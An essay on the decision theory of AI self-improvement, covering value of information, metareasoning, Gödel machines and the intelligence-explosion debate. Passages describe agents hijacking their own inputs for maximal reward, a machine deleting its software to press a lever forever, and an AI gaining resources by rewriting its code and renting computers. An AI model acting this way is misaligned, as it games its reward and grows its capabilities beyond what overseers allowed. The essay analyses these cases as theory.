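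In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give a knowledge-seeking agent the utility function *u*(*h*) = −ρ(*h*), where *h* is the history of its actions and observations, and ρ(*h*) is the total prior probability of the environments that still fit that history. The agent gains utility by ruling out environments. Ring and Orseau compare it with three other agents, which seek reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions, and give all four a "delusion box" that lets them rewrite their own inputs. They argue, mostly informally, that the reward seeker would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, the goal seeker to produce the observations that count as success, and the predictor to make its inputs easy to predict. The knowledge seeker would not keep using the box, because it can't learn anything from inputs it wrote itself.

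In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explains that a reward seeker has to divide its time between collecting known rewards and exploring for better ones. A knowledge seeker has no such trade-off, since exploring is its goal. For the same reason, it lacks the chess machine's reason to stop investigating. The chess machine wants information only as a means, so it should stop once the remaining facts would no longer improve its play enough to justify the effort.

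The first version of the knowledge-seeking agent had a serious flaw. It might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". It worked only in deterministic environments, where nothing happens by chance, and it would count noise as knowledge because each random flicker on the screen would rule out many of the deterministic environments it was still considering. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a replacement that doesn't make this mistake and also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

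According to Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, early designs for curious machines rewarded a learner for observations it had failed to predict. Pure noise supplies an endless stream of those, a difficulty researchers call the noisy TV problem. Later designs reward learning progress, the rate at which the learner's prediction errors shrink. Noise earns nothing under these designs because the learner never gets better at predicting it.

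An engineer might add a curiosity reward only because exploring helps a robot learn its job, but the robot then pursues knowledge as a final goal. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence of how machines with other goals would behave, and the same is true of a machine built to want self-improvement.

### Gaps the system does not know about

To use Howard's formula, an agent needs a list of possible results and a probability for each. That seems to rule out valuing anything the agent can't describe in advance. Skyrms shows that the formula is more flexible than this. Someone about to think hard about a problem may hope for a flash of insight without being able to say what it would be. She can still assign probabilities to how confident she will be afterwards. Good's theorem holds for her if, for any claim *q* and any probability *r*,

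P(*q* | my later probability for *q* will be *r*) = *r*

She trusts her future change of mind, so if she knew she would end up 90% sure of something, she would be 90% sure of it now.

The system choosing between A and B can do the same. Suppose it expects some unspecified experience to have a 44% chance of leaving it 73% sure of B and a 56% chance of leaving it 14% sure of B. The experience is then worth 0.20 to it, as much as the 80% test, even though the system doesn't know what the experience will be.

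This works only if the system already has the relevant possibilities and actions in mind. Suppose there is also an option C that always gives a payoff of 1, but the system has never thought of it. Finding C would raise its payoff from 0.60 to 1, but by its own estimate, searching for new options has no value. It could use experience to estimate that value roughly. If one in ten of its past searches for new options found one this good, another search is worth about 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Without such a record, I can't see what it could base an estimate on.

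Mistaken confidence also keeps a system from noticing that it lacks information. If the system is 90% sure of A, the 80% test is worthless to it, because even a result naming B would leave it 69% sure of A. If B is in fact right, the test would probably indicate B, but the system has no reason to run it, even if it is free.

An agent can stay wrong in this way indefinitely. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents a theorem that an agent's prior beliefs can bias it permanently, even if it gives every hypothesis some probability. A learner that passively received enough data would correct the bias, but an agent chooses its own actions and may never take the ones that would show it the truth. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that wants only to keep its own program intact, in a world that briefly deletes the program whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action, so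 it never finds out if the action later becomes harmless.

A system's motive to improve depends on which gaps it believes it has in its information, and these may not be the gaps that most hinder its goals. Experiments are needed to determine how well current models detect their own gaps.

### Looking something up or changing the system

An agent can fill many gaps in its information by looking something up. A language model in use is a fixed function that takes in a context (the text it is given) and outputs probabilities for what comes next. When an agent built on such a model searches the web or reads a file, it changes the context but not the function. Amayuelas and colleagues call this "interaction-level exploration". They contrast it with "model-level adaptation", in which the system uses what it has observed to get better at predicting its environment. The improvement can be in the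 model's parameters, a memory, or a stored set of hypotheses.

If an agent needs a fact only once and can easily find it, looking it up is enough. If it needs the fact often, remembering it may be better. When each lookup takes 0.05 units of effort and building a reliable memory takes 1, the memory saves effort after 20 lookups. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does some of both. When it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it retrieves outside information and turns it into an "AppCard" that reduces its uncertainty later. The curiosity in the title is a means of operating the app, not an end in itself.

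An agent usually has to decide what to remember before it knows what it will need. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) says a memory's value depends partly on what the agent loses by committing early and on how hard the information is to retrieve. An agent that has seen every fact it needs could still benefit from a better memory if it kept the wrong facts or can't retrieve the right ones in time.

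Other gaps require learning, because no document contains the answer. Amayuelas and colleagues imagine two agents studying a new material. One comes up with various hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts, runs the experiment that would best distinguish them, and carries the revised hypotheses into the next round. The researchers argue that current language-model agents work like the first, but leave open whether some of the computation a model does within its context counts as adaptation.

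A system may also be unable to make good use of what it finds. Skyrms mentions a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly on the evidence and then picks the worst action. With the 80% test, such an agent's expected payoff would be 0.20, lower than the 0.60 from committing to A beforehand. If it knows this about itself, it should refuse the test or repair how it chooses, and the repair would raise its expected payoff with the test from 0.20 to 0.80. A system might also have the information but lack the time to think it through, and then the value of computation is what matters.

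### When it is better not to look

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". That is fair if the conclusion is meant to cover every observation a real agent could make, since the proof's assumptions often fail.

The most common reason not to gather information is that it costs more than it is worth. The 80% test is worth running at a price of 0.15 but not at 0.25. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into language-model agents that can ask a user questions, weighing the expected gain from an answer against the effort of giving one. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Delay can also count against gathering information, even if each observation is free. Skyrms points out that an agent with an endless supply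 of free information would never act if it always took more before acting.

Looking can also change what the agent is looking at. In a film scene that Skyrms recounts, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, used 60 short stories about time travel to test whether language models notice this kind of problem. In one, a dance will happen only if a golden dragon head is on the troupe's van and the troupe goes to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that the head is already on the van. The model can read various records and then go back in time to make one change, such as loading the head, but whatever it has read must remain true. A photo taken after the van left may show the head still in the hall, and a model that has seen this can no longer load it, so looking at the photo cuts the chance of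 success from 100% to 30%.

Four of the five models often read records they should have left alone, doing so in 28% to 72% of the relevant episodes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 56% and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best possible policy. It generally understood the rule, since after reading such a record it either gave up on the blocked change or tried it while saying that it would fail. When Zhang added a general reminder under every record, saying that reading it could rule out some changes, Sonnet read the harmful ones only 1% of the time. It seems to have assumed that reading a record had no downside unless something prompted it to check.

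An agent should also avoid experiences that it expects to distort its judgement. Ulysses believed that the sirens' song would convince him the rocks were safe, so he arranged not to hear it, and to be unable to act on it if he did. The theorem requires an agent to trust its future changes of mind, and Ulysses could not trust this one.

The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news of taking it would be. Skyrms illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A visible box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a good predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Someone offers you a free look inside the opaque box before you choose. An evidential decision theorist would decline, because they would expect to take both boxes after looking, and that would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.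 Under causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, the free look never does harm.

Bostrom adds that the usual models assume other agents can't see what the agent knows. Suppose two farmers know that one of their crops will fail, with equal chances for each, and a farmer values a full crop at 1, half a crop at 0.8 and no crop at 0. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 0.8. A farmer who secretly learned whose crop would fail could share only when it was their own, and would expect 0.9. But if the other farmer can see that this farmer knows, any offer to share reveals that this farmer's crop will fail. The other farmer then refuses, and each expects 0.5. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends Howard's theory to cases like this, in which competitors respond to what an agent has learned.

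Finally, Bostrom notes that an agent's final goals may involve not knowing certain things. A system whose goal is to mark exams without knowing who wrote them loses something by learning a name, even if the name would make its marks more accurate. If the loss is greater than the value of the information, the system has no reason to look. Hiding the names, by contrast, does not reduce a system's reason to want them.

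## How limited computing power and weak algorithms give a reason to improve

A chess machine has the full position and all the rules, which together determine the best moves. It still isn't guaranteed to find one, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games and no computer could follow more than a tiny fraction of them. It lacks computing power, so it has a reason to improve even when it has no more information to gather.

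### What a computation is worth

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the theory of when to stop thinking back to 1968, when James Matheson adapted Howard's value of information to computations and Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. Russell and Wefald applied it to game-playing programs in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) and gave a general theory in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Researchers call the subject metareasoning because the system reasons about which reasoning to do.

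Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the book's definition. Let α be the action the system would take now, and α′ the action it would take after a computation *S*. The value of the computation is the gain from switching to α′, minus the cost of the time:

V(*S*) = U(α′) − U(α) − TC(*S*)

The system doesn't know a computation's result in advance, so it has to use the expected gain. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) gives a rule for when to stop computing. The system keeps carrying out the computation with the highest expected net benefit until none has a positive net benefit, then takes the action that looks best.

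Suppose a chess machine is choosing between two moves. Move A is worth 0.60. The machine estimates move B at 0.55, but B is really worth either 0.75, with probability 1/3, or 0.45, with probability 2/3. If the machine checks B's true value before moving, it will play B in the first case and A in the second, for an expected result of 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.65. Without the check it would play A and get 0.60. The check therefore adds 0.05 on average, so the machine should make it if the computing time it uses is worth 0.02, but not if that time is worth 0.06.

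Further computation, like new information, is useful only because it might change the decision. Russell's game-playing program uses this principle to save work by ignoring a position if no change in its value could alter which move looks best.

The arithmetic is the same as for the value of information, but here the 1/3 probability only reflects the machine's failure to work out what B is worth, which the rules of chess already determine. A perfect reasoner, such as the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, would already know B's worth and gain nothing from checking.

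Agents often think and gather information in the same step. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's comparison of benefit and cost to AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It covers the model's own reasoning, using tools to solve problems, gathering evidence and checking results. A single tool call may both return new information and act on the screen, so the paper doesn't treat every tool call as pure computation.

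A computation can also be valuable because of the computations it leads to. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines a computation's value assuming that the system continues in the best possible way afterwards, and subtracts a penalty for all the later steps as well. This value is hard to calculate, so many programs calculate a simpler one, as if they would act after just one more computation.

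This shortcut makes them stop too early. Suppose B is worth 0.90 if two independent points both turn out in its favour, each with probability 1/3, and 0.40 otherwise. One favourable result raises the estimate for B only to 0.57, still below A's 0.60, so neither check seems worthwhile alone. But a machine that makes the second check whenever the first goes well can expect to gain 0.033. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.01, the expected reduction is only 0.013. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues whenever the shortcut does, so the shortcut never continues for too long. A system that relies on it may undervalue thinking, and therefore anything that would help it think.

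Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a system should think. If every computation costs *c*, then under the best policy

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / *c*

The policy can't gain more than perfect information would provide, and it shouldn't expect to lose more from computing than it gains. In the first example, perfect information is worth 0.05, so the average number of computations is at most 2.5 if each one lowers utility by 0.02, and at most 25 if each lowers it by 0.002. In some problems, a run of inconclusive results can keep even the best policy computing for much longer, although very long runs are exponentially unlikely.

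### Speed, memory and copies

Faster hardware is valuable because it reduces the penalty for each computation. Suppose checking move B carries a penalty of 0.06 on the machine's present processor, and the penalty is inversely proportional to the processor's speed.

| Processor speed | Cost of the check | Net gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.060 | 0 (not worth checking) |
| 3× | 0.020 | 0.030 |
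| 9× | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| 27× | 0.002 | 0.048 |

The first tripling of speed adds 0.030, the second 0.013 and the third 0.004. No processor could gain more than 0.05 from this check. But a real game offers many possible checks, and a faster machine has time for some that a slower one should skip, so the total gains from extra speed needn't shrink this quickly.

Speed is most useful when a system has to meet a deadline, and less useful when the work multiplies at every step. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a machine that examines every line must do about 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. Making it a thousand times faster would let it look less than two moves further, counting each side's move separately. As Hall pointed out, speed changes only how soon a program reaches its results. It can't correct a faulty estimate. If the machine wrongly treats B's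 value as exactly 0.55, it will have no reason to check, however fast it runs.

Extra memory lets a system avoid repeating work. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a trade-off between a program's size and its running time. A program can store answers it needs often, and in the extreme case it looks up every answer in one large table. Each addition of memory generally saves less time than the one before. The answers must also be worked out before they can be stored, and some problems have too many to store. Chess, for example, has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. But a shortage of memory can also make a task impossible. If a proof requires more intermediate results than the machine can hold, a faster processor won't help it finish.

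Parallel copies help most with tasks that don't depend on each other. For example, ten copies of a chess robot can play ten games at once. Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, published a version of the chess example in which the robot may want to copy itself for this reason, "depending on how its values are encoded". If its utility depends only on the games it plays itself, other copies are useful only as assistants.

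Copies are less useful as assistants when some steps must wait for the results of others. According to a formula known as Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* copies finish it faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a tenth of the work is sequential and the copies coordinate perfectly, 10 copies are 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of copies can be more than 10 times as fast. Omohundro recalled that fifteen researchers and graduate students examined about 30 lines of code in a parallel programming language over about six months before anyone noticed that a rare sequence of events could make it fail. Copies of a machine might be better than people at checking such code, but they would still have to check it.

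All this hardware needs energy, which Omohundro expects to be the main limit on computing. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer can avoid most of this loss by copying out its answer and then running the computation backwards, which restores its memory without erasing it. A system that wanted more computing power would therefore have reason to look for more energy or for hardware that wastes less.

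### Better algorithms

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It evaluated about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider perhaps three. The match was close because Kasparov was far better at choosing which positions to consider. A machine with an equally selective method could have played well on much weaker hardware.

Russell and Wefald's work on the board game Othello shows how much computation a better search method can save. The standard method, alpha-beta search, searches to a fixed depth but skips branches that can't affect the result. Russell and Wefald's 1989 program examined far fewer positions than an alpha-beta program and still beat it soundly. Russell then tested an improved program that used the stopping rule to choose each position it examined. Both sides used the same function to evaluate positions.

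| Opponent | Games won by Russell's program | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger at depth 6. Counting positions also leaves out the considerable work of choosing them. Russell's formula for the value of examining a position was too slow to calculate in full during play, so the program used tables and approximations. But the difference in positions examined grew from about fivefold at depth 2 to sixtyfold at depth 6. A better algorithm's advantage can grow as problems get harder, whereas a faster processor speeds up the same program by roughly the same factor on every problem.

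Bostrom discusses better algorithms under the heading "technological perfection", meaning more efficient ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs. A system has to weigh the benefits of a technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with the technology it already has. For example, a new search method might make a chess machine's stored results useless. Bostrom adds that efficiency depends on whose goals are being considered. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose them.

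Bounded optimality helps separate weak algorithms from weak hardware. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose it as a replacement for perfect rationality, which no real machine can achieve. Roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware in the same environment. Such an agent would gain nothing from rewriting its algorithms, but it might still benefit from a faster processor. A different program might then be best, so a hardware upgrade can create a new reason to rewrite software.

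### Dividing resources among the parts

A system made of many parts has to decide which of them to improve. Omohundro's answer is the "Resource Balance Principle". At the best allocation, a little more of a given resource would raise expected utility by the same amount in every part. If it would add more in one part than in another, the system could raise expected utility by moving some of the resource to the part where it adds more.

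Suppose two programs share 40 units of memory. With *m* units, the first takes 900/*m* seconds and the second takes 100/*m*. If they get 20 units each, they take 45 + 5 = 50 seconds in total. If the first gets 30 units and the second gets 10, they take 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, which is the lowest possible total. At that point, a little extra memory would save either program about one second per unit, so moving memory between them can't reduce the total.

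Omohundro applies the principle to the time a system spends on learning, the accuracy of its calculations, the theorems it stores, and the number and type of its processors. He even applies it to the relative sizes of an animal's heart and lungs. If he is right, a self-improving system would divide its resources among several upgrades. Each improvement to its processor would bring less than the last, until the same resources would bring more if used for memory or a better algorithm.

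The principle depends on returns that diminish smoothly. If each of the two programs needed at least 30 units of memory to run, an equal split of 40 units would leave both useless, and the system should run only one. The system wouldn't discover this by making small adjustments, because a program gains nothing from extra memory until it has 30 units.

Deciding how to divide resources also uses resources, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Omohundro argues that this regress ends because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking about acting. He is right, but a real system still needs a way to find that point without doing the calculations it is trying to avoid. Liu notes that approximation is unavoidable in Russell and Wefald's theory because the system doesn't know the utilities in advance.

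### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains how a Gödel machine would find rewrites that it can prove worthwhile. Its initial program has two parts that share the processor. One part interacts with the environment and can use any ordinary learning method. The other searches for rewrites and for proofs that they are worthwhile.

The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. The axioms describe its hardware, the resources its operations use, its utility function, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the initial program itself. Because the axioms cover the whole program, the machine can prove theorems about any part of it, including the part that searches for proofs.

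The searcher runs many short programs, each of which can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it. A short program can extend its proof only with axioms, valid inferences and direct observations of the machine's own state, so it can't insert a false step. When it asks for a check, the machine tests whether the last line of the proof has this form:

u(switch to the rewrite at time *t*) > u(keep the present program at time *t*)

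If the line has this form and enough time remains before *t*, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of its software.

Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite the search might find later. The machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that switching is worth more than further search, so it won't accept a small gain now if it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber calls these rewrites "globally optimal", but they are optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and current searcher. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never find.

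Some rewrites should be easy to justify. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, when the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. He also imagines a machine that spends 10 years of its 100-year lifetime building faster hardware. If its reward is proportional to the work it does, and it does no other work during those 10 years, the new hardware must be more than 11% faster to increase the machine's total reward. With a 20-year lifetime, it would have to be more than twice as fast. If the most rewarding activity is pressing a lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can also change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

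The requirement for proof excludes many useful rewrites as well as harmful ones. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore be unable to prove that some good rewrites are useful, even with unlimited computing power. In practice, it also has to ignore any rewrite it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has.

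The search could take far too long. The searcher gives each short program running time in proportion to a probability assigned in advance. If there are 10 possible instructions, a given 20-instruction program has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the search may take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. At a billion steps a second, 10²⁰ steps take about 3,000 years. Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of growth as problems get harder, but order of growth doesn't account for constant factors, even ones as large as 10²⁰. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find that rewrite with the slow searcher. Schmidhuber suggests giving the machine useful theorems at the start so that it doesn't have to prove them.

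Better theorem provers would shorten the search, but they wouldn't solve the problem of choosing axioms. The machine needs true assumptions about how its environment will respond, possibly for the rest of its life. Schmidhuber allows these to be probabilistic and very general, such as that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. But weaker assumptions make it harder to prove that a particular rewrite will raise expected reward. If an assumption is false, a valid proof may lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite.

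Programmers improve software all the time by running the new version and seeing whether it works better. Schmidhuber therefore seems wrong to argue that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. His earlier success-story algorithm also relied on experience, undoing changes that had not led to faster gains in reward. Ren and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement and mention early attempts to implement one. The modern agents they survey mostly rely on feedback instead of proof.

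### Diminishing returns and the cost of improving

Testing an improvement is usually easier than proving it, but it still takes time and computing power. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm with high confidence that a new version of a program is 1% better. Turchin gives 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses as an example of such a result. Playing that many games takes a home computer about a day.

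This estimate looks too low. If there are no draws, a new version that is no better than the old one would still win at least 5,050 of 10,000 games about one time in six. The programmer would need 40,000 games for the expected score to be two standard deviations above even. An improvement half as large would require 160,000 games, or 16 days of testing at the same speed. Smaller improvements are therefore less valuable and also take more testing to confirm.

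Turchin also argues that returns diminish logarithmically at each level of self-improvement, such as hardware, learning and code. For example, if every doubling of computing power adds one point to a system's performance, each point requires twice as much additional computing power as the one before. But Turchin suggests that gains at different levels could multiply, and counts around 30 sublevels. A 10% gain at each sublevel would make the system about 17 times as capable. This assumes that the gains are independent, which they often won't be. For instance, if two upgrades remove the same delay, the second adds nothing. Returns also don't always diminish logarithmically, since the advantage of Russell's Othello algorithm grew as the search got deeper.

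A system has to compare all the utility it loses by finding, testing and installing an improvement with the utility it gains over all later decisions. Suppose that the chess machine loses 6 units of utility each time it triples its speed, and that every later decision resembles the choice between A and B. The first tripling adds 0.030 units per decision, so the machine recovers the loss after 200 decisions. The second takes 450 decisions, and the third takes 1,350. A machine that expects to make 1,000 more decisions should triple its speed twice and then stop.

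Turchin warns of an "optimization trap", in which a system expects so much from further improvement that it never returns to its original task. He suggests that competition could discourage this, because a system with a rival may prefer a small, quick and predictable improvement. Hay and colleagues' results imply that a system following the best policy would also avoid the trap if its possible payoff were limited and each computation subtracted a fixed amount from it, since that policy stops computing with probability one. But a system with endless tasks and no preference for finishing them sooner might never begin them, because it might always find it worthwhile to improve a little more first.

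## Whether information or raw power is the shortage that matters

A system with limited resources can't get all the information, processors and algorithms it could use, so it has to decide which shortage to reduce first. Researchers have argued for decades about whether a lack of information or limited thinking ability holds an intelligent machine back more. Most of them wanted to know how fast such a machine could improve, but their arguments also bear on what it would choose to improve. However, the shortage that limits a system isn't always the one it should work on.

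### How the two inputs combine

Suppose a system has 1 unit of information and 9 units of power, and its results depend on both. The effect of adding more of either depends on how the two combine.

| How the inputs combine | Result now | With one more unit of information | With one more unit of power | Extra power that does as much as one more unit of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scarcer input sets the result | 1 | 2 | 1 | No amount |
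| The result is √(information × power) | 3 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 9 units |
| The inputs are interchangeable, so the result is their sum | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 unit |

If the scarcer input determines the result, one more unit of information doubles it, while one more unit of power doesn't change it. If the inputs are interchangeable, a unit of either adds the same amount, so the system should buy the cheaper one. With the square-root formula, it should buy a unit of information unless that would cost more than nine units of power would.

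Two people can disagree about a system for different reasons. They may agree that the scarcer input limits the result but disagree about whether information or power is scarcer, in which case each could be right about a different system. Or they may agree about how much the system has of each but disagree about whether more thinking can make up for missing data. The second disagreement is harder to settle and matters more, because it affects every system.

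In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives an example of inputs that can't replace each other. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of effort, but the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second takes 2, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 in total. A machine that made buns without any effort would free 9 units, which isn't enough for a tenth meal because the tenth hot dog takes 10.

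Knowing what limits a system also doesn't settle what it should improve. If it lacks information but getting more would take more resources than it can spare, it may do best to improve nothing. If information and power are interchangeable, neither is a bottleneck, but the system should still choose whichever takes fewer resources to increase. The best choice also changes as the system improves. After gaining eight units of information, the system in the table would have nine units of each input, and if the scarcer input sets the result, it would then need more of both.

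### The case for raw power

Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using thought to build larger, faster or better-designed minds that can then think more. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. He thinks the returns are probably large enough for an AI's self-improvement to sustain itself in a similar way.

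Yudkowsky draws part of his evidence from evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy and is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra thinking had soon stopped being useful to our ancestors, a more efficient brain would have shrunk and done the same work on less energy, but their brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, and suggests that larger brains may have made better algorithms more valuable in turn.

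This is good evidence that hardware and algorithms support each other, but it is weaker evidence about the role of information. Yudkowsky himself discusses the objection that much of the human advantage comes from language and writing, which let people build on others' discoveries. He doubts that all such gains are in the past, but the effects of better brains are hard to separate from those of more knowledge, since our ancestors gained both.

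Within raw power, he expects algorithms to matter more than speed, noting that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons. He also expects an AI to prefer improvements that pay off quickly. An investment that adds 0.1% to a system's resources in an hour can beat one that multiplies them by 100 in a year. If the system can reinvest its gains every hour at the same rate, its resources grow more than 6,000-fold in a year. The AI should therefore rewrite its own code and rent existing computers long before it builds a chip factory.

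In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and Goertzel argue that slow experiments would not hold back an AI that understands its own design. They say companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. They think it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run out of scientists and reached the fastest possible rate of experiment at the same time, and that if the world had twice as many scientists, some would find quicker experiments. Similarly, an AI might not need to wait for a silicon crystal to grow if it could get the same information from tiny experiments.

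This is only an argument that thinking is the scarcer input today. Suppose laboratories have 1 unit of thinking and enough experimental capacity for 9 units. More thinking could multiply their results by nine, but after that they would need more experimental capacity. Loosemore and Goertzel predict an AI with up to 1,000 times human intelligence, so they need the limits on experiments to be very high, or to rise as scientists get better at designing experiments. They expect the limits to rise, but admit they have no solid basis for saying where the limits are.

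Their fallback is that an AI whose software proved too complex for it to improve could run the same software a thousand times faster. But they also say that to move to faster hardware, the AI would have to set up a laboratory and do experiments, some of which might be slow. It would then be trying to make up for weak algorithms with hardware that it couldn't build without more information.

### The case for knowledge

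In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and they and colleagues later collected the exchange in a book. One of their disagreements was about Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could change the rules of thumb it used to search for new ideas, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Eurisko worked well at first, but then its progress stalled.

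Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that it simply had too little knowledge. He later led Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a program had enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck in AI and that improving a program's design would bring only limited progress.

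Lenat thought a lack of knowledge was the main thing holding AI back. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *I Heart CYC* called this view reasonable and summed up Lenat's lesson as "architecture is overrated". If Lenat was right, an AI that redesigned itself would gain little until it knew much more, so a sudden rise in ability through redesign would be less likely. The AI would have more reason to look for things to read than to rewrite its code.

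Language models have since shown that Lenat was right about the value of knowledge, but he was wrong about how a machine would get it. They contain far more knowledge than any programmer could type in, and they learned most of it by predicting internet text. Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's orderly database well before they could use ordinary human writing. One reader of his post asked whether an AI might skip such databases and learn directly from Wikipedia, digitised books and the open web, which is roughly what happened.

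Hanson's view led him to expect too little from general methods with a lot of computing power. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and thinks his view implied that deep learning couldn't work at all. This seems unfair, since Hanson allowed that other architectures might work better than Cyc's.

The success of language models doesn't tell us whether a shortage of information or of computing power had held AI back, because developers reduced both shortages at once. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) use GPT-3 to show what more computing power can do. GPT-2 mostly babbled, while GPT-3, basically a larger version of it, could hold a conversation and write working code. But as they note, OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on much more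 text. The comparison can't show what the extra computing power would have achieved without the extra text.

The argument about Eurisko is partly about words. Yudkowsky defines insight as a kind of knowledge, but a rule for where a program should search is also part of the program's algorithm. Better rules would have reduced either shortage, depending on whether one calls them knowledge or part of the algorithm.

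François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that the bottleneck lies outside the machine. He thought a mind can't become much more intelligent through changes to its brain alone, just as a factory can't produce more by speeding up only its conveyor belt. As evidence, he argued that children who grow up in the wild don't develop ordinary human abilities and that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. He thought most human intelligence lies in books, computers, science and other shared tools. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that can include the use of technology.

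Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He replied that chimpanzees also have surroundings but don't build rockets. He also argued that human brains differ too little to show what a much better brain could do, since nobody has ever had one 100 times as large or 10,000 times as fast. Yudkowsky found it startling that Chollet thought our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, and offered some rough numbers in response.

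Yudkowsky guessed that AI might progress 50 times faster if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had access only to ordinary computers. If they thought at their present speed but had processors 1,000 times as fast, he guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 5 at most. These guesses make the disagreement clearer than most of the arguments do. They resemble the square-root formula, under which more of either input helps but neither can multiply the results by 1,000 on its own. Chollet's claim about brains implies that the first factor should be close to 1 instead of 50.

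### When thinking can replace data

Chollet was right that a learner needs some experience of its environment. But the MIRI reply points out that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, and uses coin flips to show how the amount depends on the algorithm. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict the next flip, uses only the number of heads and tails so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails,

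P(next flip is heads) = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

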